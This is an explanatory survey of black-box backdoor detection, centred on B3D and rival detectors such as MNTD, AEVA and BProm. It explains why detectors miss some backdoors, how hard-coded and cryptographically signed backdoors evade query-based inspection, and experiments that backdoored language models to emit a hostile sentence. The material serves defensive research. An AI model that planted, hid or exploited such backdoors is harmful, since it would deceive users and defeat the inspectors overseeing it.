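DeBackdoor had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on WaNet and LIRA, but AUROC does not depend on where the inspector sets the cut-off. The LIRA models trained on CIFAR-10 with a single target class had an average smoothed rate of 75%, well below the standard cut-off of 95%. The clean models averaged 16%, so a lower cut-off would separate the two groups. Popovic and colleagues recommend lowering it in such cases, but an inspector with only one suspicious model may not know that it needs a lower cut-off.

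### Why all-to-all backdoors produce no outlier

In the all-to-all versions of WaNet and LIRA, the trigger makes the model label each input as the next class, so a 3 is labeled as a 4. Popovic and colleagues point out that the outlier test fails if many classes then have small masks.

B3D may fail even earlier. It looks for a patch that sends images from all classes to, say, class 4, but the planted trigger does this only to the 3s. With ten equally common classes, the trigger works on only a tenth of the images, so it is a poor solution to B3D's optimization problem. The search would probably return a large mask for every class, much as it does for a clean model. The outlier test would then flag no class, just as when all the masks are small.

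DeBackdoor handles these attacks by searching with images from one source class at a time. B3D could do the same, but it would need about ten times as many searches for a ten-class model and a new rule for deciding whether the model is backdoored.

### Was B3D's search the problem?

DeBackdoor beats B3D on the challenge models. Popovic and colleagues suggest this is because B3D optimises a less continuous objective and uses hill climbing, which accepts only improvements and can get stuck.

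The criticism of the objective does not apply to B3D as published, because B3D minimises cross-entropy, which changes smoothly with the probability of the target class. In the earlier example, raising "Stop" from 30% to 45% would lower the cross-entropy from 1.20 to 0.80, although the label stays the same. The two objectives are closely related. For a model with two classes, DeBackdoor's formula with raw scores and λ = 1 equals the target class's probability, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of that probability. The criticism applies better to AEVA, which uses only labels.

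Calling B3D hill climbing is also inaccurate, because B3D averages over 50 random draws and moves a whole distribution. It could still get stuck once most of its mask probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so annealing might well help. But Popovic and colleagues did not test this directly, since the experiment they cite varies the number of annealing steps and does not compare annealing with another search. They also do not say which settings they used for B3D.

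Neural Cleanse provides better evidence of why B3D failed, since it has the same basic objective but can compute gradients exactly. In figures that Popovic and colleagues took mostly from an earlier study, it detected 75% to 100% of models with patch triggers and one target class. It detected 13% to 51% when the trigger was a colour filter over the whole image, and at most 23% when a patch worked only on images from one source class. Better gradients would not have prevented these failures in B3D, so its assumptions about the trigger are probably a bigger weakness than its search.

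DeBackdoor avoids much of this problem because the inspector specifies the type of trigger to search for. For WaNet, it searches directly over the warp's settings, which are 18 to 72 numbers. Popovic and colleagues compare the method to antivirus software, which scans for known types of threat, and accept that it may miss an attack it has no template for. Its perfect scores on WaNet therefore show how well it finds a warp when the inspector has specified that type of trigger.

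### Hard-coded backdoors

B3D's worst published result comes from a task it wasn't designed for. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested it on agents that play games from screen images. A backdoored agent plays badly when a 3×3 patch appears in a corner of the screen, and the detector has to decide at each step of a game whether the backdoor is active. B3D was designed to give one verdict on a whole classifier before anyone uses it, so Guo and Huang adapted it to look for a trigger and then use that trigger to pick out suspicious steps. The adapted version scored an AUROC of 0.500, exactly chance, on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

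They ran B3D only on what they call hard-coded backdoors. In these, the agent contains two players, a normal one and one that loses on purpose, and an if-statement switches to the loser when the trigger appears. The normal player has learned nothing about the trigger. If the if-statement requires an exact match, a patch with eight of its nine pixels right has no more effect than an empty one, so B3D's search has no signal to follow toward the trigger.

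Other methods also failed on the hard-coded backdoors. STRIP scored just under 0.5 on them, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 on learned backdoors in the same three games. But PolicyGuard, which learns how the agent normally plays and looks for unusual moves, scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on the hard-coded ones. Guo and Huang did not test B3D on learned backdoors, on which Neural Cleanse scored between 0.69 and 0.74.

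These scores are weak evidence of how well B3D detects backdoors in image classifiers, but a dishonest vendor could use the same trick with those classifiers. The attacker in B3D's threat model runs the service and could put an if-statement in front of a clean classifier, leaving no learned backdoor for B3D to find.

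## How does B3D compare with other ways of finding backdoors?

MNTD, a detector that also works by queries alone, came before B3D. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) described it in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, 17 months before the B3D preprint appeared. Like B3D, it judges a whole classifier by the probabilities the classifier returns. On a poster for their paper, however, Dong and colleagues called B3D the first method for detecting backdoors in the black-box setting, and Junfeng Guo, Ang Li and Cong Liu wrote in *AEVA*, presented at ICLR 2022, that they knew of no other.

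### MNTD and what B3D added

MNTD learns from examples of backdoored models. The inspector trains 2,048 normal classifiers and 2,048 backdoored ones for the same task as the suspicious model, giving each backdoored one a randomly chosen trigger, target class and poisoning rate. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the normal classifiers for CIFAR-10 got only 39% of test images right, because the inspector had just 2% of the training data.

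The inspector then feeds the same ten inputs, which start as random noise, to every reference model. With ten classes, this produces 100 probabilities per model, and the inspector trains a small neural network to predict from them whether a model has a backdoor. At the same time, the inspector uses gradients to adjust the ten inputs so that they better separate models with backdoors from those without. Computing these gradients requires weights, but only those of the inspector's own models. From the suspicious model, the inspector needs only the outputs for the final ten inputs.

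MNTD's average AUROC was 0.97 in nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. On CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, it scored 0.92, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.54, barely better than chance. The Neural Cleanse result is hard to reconcile with its 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Dong and colleagues' tests. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues' target models were much weaker, with 61% accuracy on clean images instead of about 89%. A weak classifier may switch labels after a small change to an image even without a backdoor, which would make the infected class harder to spot. B3D compares classes in the same way, so it might also work poorly on weak models.

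B3D's novelty was inverting triggers without gradients. Dong and colleagues noted that all earlier trigger-inversion methods needed gradients. MNTD gives the inspector only a score, whereas B3D gives a target class and a patch, which a customer can test by pasting the patch onto a few images. B3D also needs no reference models. DeBackdoor, from Popovic and colleagues, later inverted triggers without gradients using a different search method.

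The two methods also differ in how much work each new model takes. MNTD's inspector first has to train thousands of networks, although 256 gave good results, and can then check any number of models for that task with ten queries each. B3D starts again with every model and probably needs millions of queries each time.

### AEVA: detection from labels alone

Both methods need probabilities. Junfeng Guo's team wanted a detector for services that return only the winning label. They replaced the search for a patch with a search for an adversarial perturbation, a list of numbers μ to add to an image x so that the model assigns it to class t:

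minimise over μ: Σ ℓ(t, f(x + μ)) + λ·|μ|, summing over the images x.

Here |μ| is the sum of the absolute values in μ. Pasting a patch p with mask m onto an image x adds m·p − m·x to the image. AEVA drops the m·x term, which depends on the image, and searches for μ = m·p. Junfeng Guo's team prove that this changes the loss by at most a constant times the size of the patch. The constant depends on how sharply the model's output can change, so the bound may be loose for a real network.

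To test class t, AEVA works as follows:

1. Take 40 clean images from each class.
2. Use the images from class t to move each of the others close to the point where the model switches its label to t. Elsewhere, a small change usually leaves the label alone and reveals nothing.
3. Add random noise, see which versions the model labels t, and estimate the slopes from the results.
4. Use the slopes to find a small perturbation for each image, then divide it by its total size.
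5. Record the largest entry of each perturbation, called its peak, and keep the highest peak as the score for class t.

After scoring every class, AEVA looks for an outlier with the MAD and flags any class more than 4 corrected deviations out.

A high peak is suspicious because a backdoored model has learned to assign the target class on the basis of a few pixels, so the perturbation concentrates on them. Junfeng Guo's team prove this for two simpler kinds of model, in the limit of many poisoned examples, and rely on experiments for deep networks. In one CIFAR-10 network, 47% of the peaks for the infected class were no higher than those for clean classes, so a test on a single image could easily miss the backdoor. With six images, the chance that no peak stands out falls to 0.47⁶, or about 1%, if the peaks are independent across images.

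The team tested AEVA on 240 infected and 240 clean models for each of three datasets. It did worst on CIFAR-10 models with ordinary pasted patches, correctly identifying 86.7% of the infected ones. Across all four attacks, it correctly identified 91.7% of the infected CIFAR-10 models and about 97% of the infected models for each of the other two datasets.

These figures look lower than B3D's 97.5% on CIFAR-10, but AEVA's scoring was stricter, counting an infected model as correct only if AEVA flagged the true target class and no other. By that rule, B3D got 130 of its 150 backdoored CIFAR-10 models right, which is also 86.7%. The two sets of models had different triggers and architectures, so the match is partly luck. Still, AEVA seems to have lost little accuracy by working from labels, and it used 400 clean images while B3D used 10,000.

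Like B3D, AEVA assumes that triggers are small and few classes are infected. Its accuracy dropped with larger patches and with three or more infected classes out of ten. Junfeng Guo's team argue that faint triggers spread over the whole image are impractical anyway, because a model sensitive enough to respond to them would also change its outputs under random noise. But they treat the noise and the trigger as alike.

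A trigger can push every pixel in the direction that helps the attack, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. In an image of 3,072 numbers that all matter equally, a trigger would have about 55 times the effect of noise of the same strength.

### Visual prompting and unfamiliar architectures

Later detectors again learned from reference models. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called BProm, which gives the suspect model a new task. BProm shrinks photographs from an unrelated dataset and surrounds each with a frame of adjustable noise. With the right frame, a classifier can sort the new photographs into its old classes while its weights stay the same.

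BProm reuses a model to classify images from new categories, with a frame added around each image. This works less well on a backdoored model. The trigger has to move images from every class into the target class, so the target class borders all the others, and the new categories fit this arrangement badly. BProm adjusts the frame by querying the model, then passes the model's answers to a classifier trained on 20 reference models.

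BProm averaged an AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on road signs over eight attacks, including WaNet, the warping attack that B3D mostly missed. But its AUROC fell to 0.607 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker blended in the trigger and poisoned only 5% of the training data, even though that backdoor worked 99.6% of the time. BProm also performs poorly on all-to-all backdoors.

| Detector | Model must return | Reference models to train | Clean CIFAR-10 images used | What the inspector gets |
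|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | probabilities | none | 10,000 | target class and a patch |
| MNTD | probabilities | 4,096 | 1,000 | a score |
| AEVA | winning label | none | 400 | target class |
| BProm | probabilities | 20 | 1,000 | a score |

An inspector limited to queries may not know the suspicious model's architecture, so the reference models may not include it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *ARCGEN* that MNTD and a similar detector did much worse on architectures missing from their reference models. Clean networks with different architectures can answer the same queries quite differently, which makes it hard to recognise the differences a backdoor causes.

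ARCGEN adds layers that process the probabilities before they reach the detector. During training, a second network learns to predict each model's architecture from the processed probabilities, while the added layers learn to prevent it from doing so. Training also makes the results more similar for models that have the same backdoor but different architectures. In tests with 16,896 models, ARCGEN improved detection on unfamiliar architectures by up to 42.5%. B3D avoids the problem of unfamiliar architectures because it compares classes within a single model.

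### Backdoors without a patch

A trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the scene. For example, an attacker might train a classifier to give green cars a chosen label. Such a semantic backdoor has no patch for B3D to recover.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer protection authority pose as a customer. The authority gives a provider a clean dataset and a training recipe, and gets back a trained model. It also trains fewer than 30 models itself, some clean and some with semantic backdoors. It then measures the distance from the provider's model to each of its clean models and takes the median. Even two honest training runs give slightly different results, so the authority uses its own models to determine what distance is suspicious.

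The method often separated clean and poisoned models completely. In the most reliable version, the provider uses adversarial training, which makes a model resist small changes to its inputs, and the authority creates test images by working backwards from the models' parameters. The authority therefore needs more access to the models than B3D requires, as well as control over the training data.

### How researchers test defences

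These results come from different models, attacks and scoring rules, so they can't be ranked reliably. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty across the field in *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Researchers mostly used simple visible patches, rarely reported how much computing the defences needed, and almost never tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues retested selected defences on harder data and stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

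The review covers nine conferences but not ICCV, where B3D appeared. B3D's evaluation still has most of the same gaps, including the lack of an attacker trying to evade it. Xu and colleagues did test MNTD against such an attacker, and their version that randomises part of the detector kept an AUROC of about 0.9 even though the attacker knew how the system worked.

Another weakness of B3D-SS is that it may not work on pre-trained models. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a USENIX Security paper, reports a benchmark of more than 30,000 models on which existing detectors that use no clean data failed on most pre-trained models. B3D-SS also uses no clean data, and Dong and colleagues tested it only on models they had trained for the purpose. The good results of B3D-SS in 2021 are therefore weak evidence that it would work on pre-trained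 models, though the benchmark does not prove that it would fail.

### Some backdoors are undetectable by queries

Better searches and tests still could not catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that if one-way functions exist, then for any training procedure an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect by queries. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. An inspector is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

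The proof uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest vendor. The vendor adds a signature checker that runs alongside the normal model. An applicant who has paid the vendor changes a few insignificant digits of the application so that they form a valid signature for the rest of it. The checker then overrides the normal model and approves the loan. Without the secret key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one input on which the model's output differs from that of a clean version.

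This is compatible with B3D's successes because the theorem establishes that some backdoors are undetectable, and B3D's tests used poisoned models, in which one patch, or a similar one, worked on nearly every image. A signature-based backdoor needs a different signature for each input, and an almost correct signature does nothing. B3D also got no signal from the hard-coded backdoors in the game-playing agents, but anyone who saw their trigger could reuse it, whereas seeing signed inputs does not help anyone sign a new one.

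The theorem requires an attacker who can build the checker into the model. The vendor in B3D's threat model can do this, but an outsider who only posts poisoned data cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checker from someone who can read the weights, so a white-box inspector might notice it. They also construct other backdoors that stay hidden even from an inspector with all the weights, but only for particular training methods on simple networks.

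*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers cannot get this kind of protection from poisoned labels alone. Suppose poisoning teaches a model to recognise the trigger, with errors on 2% of inputs that carry it and 1% of those that do not. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. A trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker's model to learn.

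The result does not guarantee that B3D will find a poisoned backdoor, because Kaneko's defender has white-box access and examples of the trigger, and an inspector with only queries has neither.

### Language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to output a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger appeared. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a random key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

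Finding an unknown trigger is much harder in a language model than in an image classifier. B3D tests a classifier one class at a time, but a language model has no fixed list of classes and an attacker may want it to produce any text, so an inspector would have to guess the harmful behaviour as well as the trigger. B3D can change pixels by small amounts as it searches, which isn't possible with words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers. The trigger could also be a writing style or a sentence structure, which no list of words would cover.

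TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, worked on backdoor detection for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes large language models as an unsolved security problem because their range of possible inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible. According to the report, trigger inversion, the basic idea behind B3D, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew and statistical analysis of weights became less effective. However, TrojAI's teams could examine the models' weights, so their results are weak evidence of how well inversion works by queries alone.

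Reese and colleagues also report that models develop "natural" trojans without any attacker, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these accidental shortcuts. The shortcuts also make false alarms harder to interpret, because a detector like B3D may find a small patch that really does control a clean model. Even after finding a backdoor, defenders have no reliable way to remove it completely without harming the model.

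Dong's later work on backdoors moved beyond image classifiers. He coauthored attacks on object detectors and text classifiers in 2022 and on text-to-image models in 2023, then a defence for these models in 2025. The defence relies on neuron activations, the values inside the network as it processes an input, so a customer with only query access could not use it.
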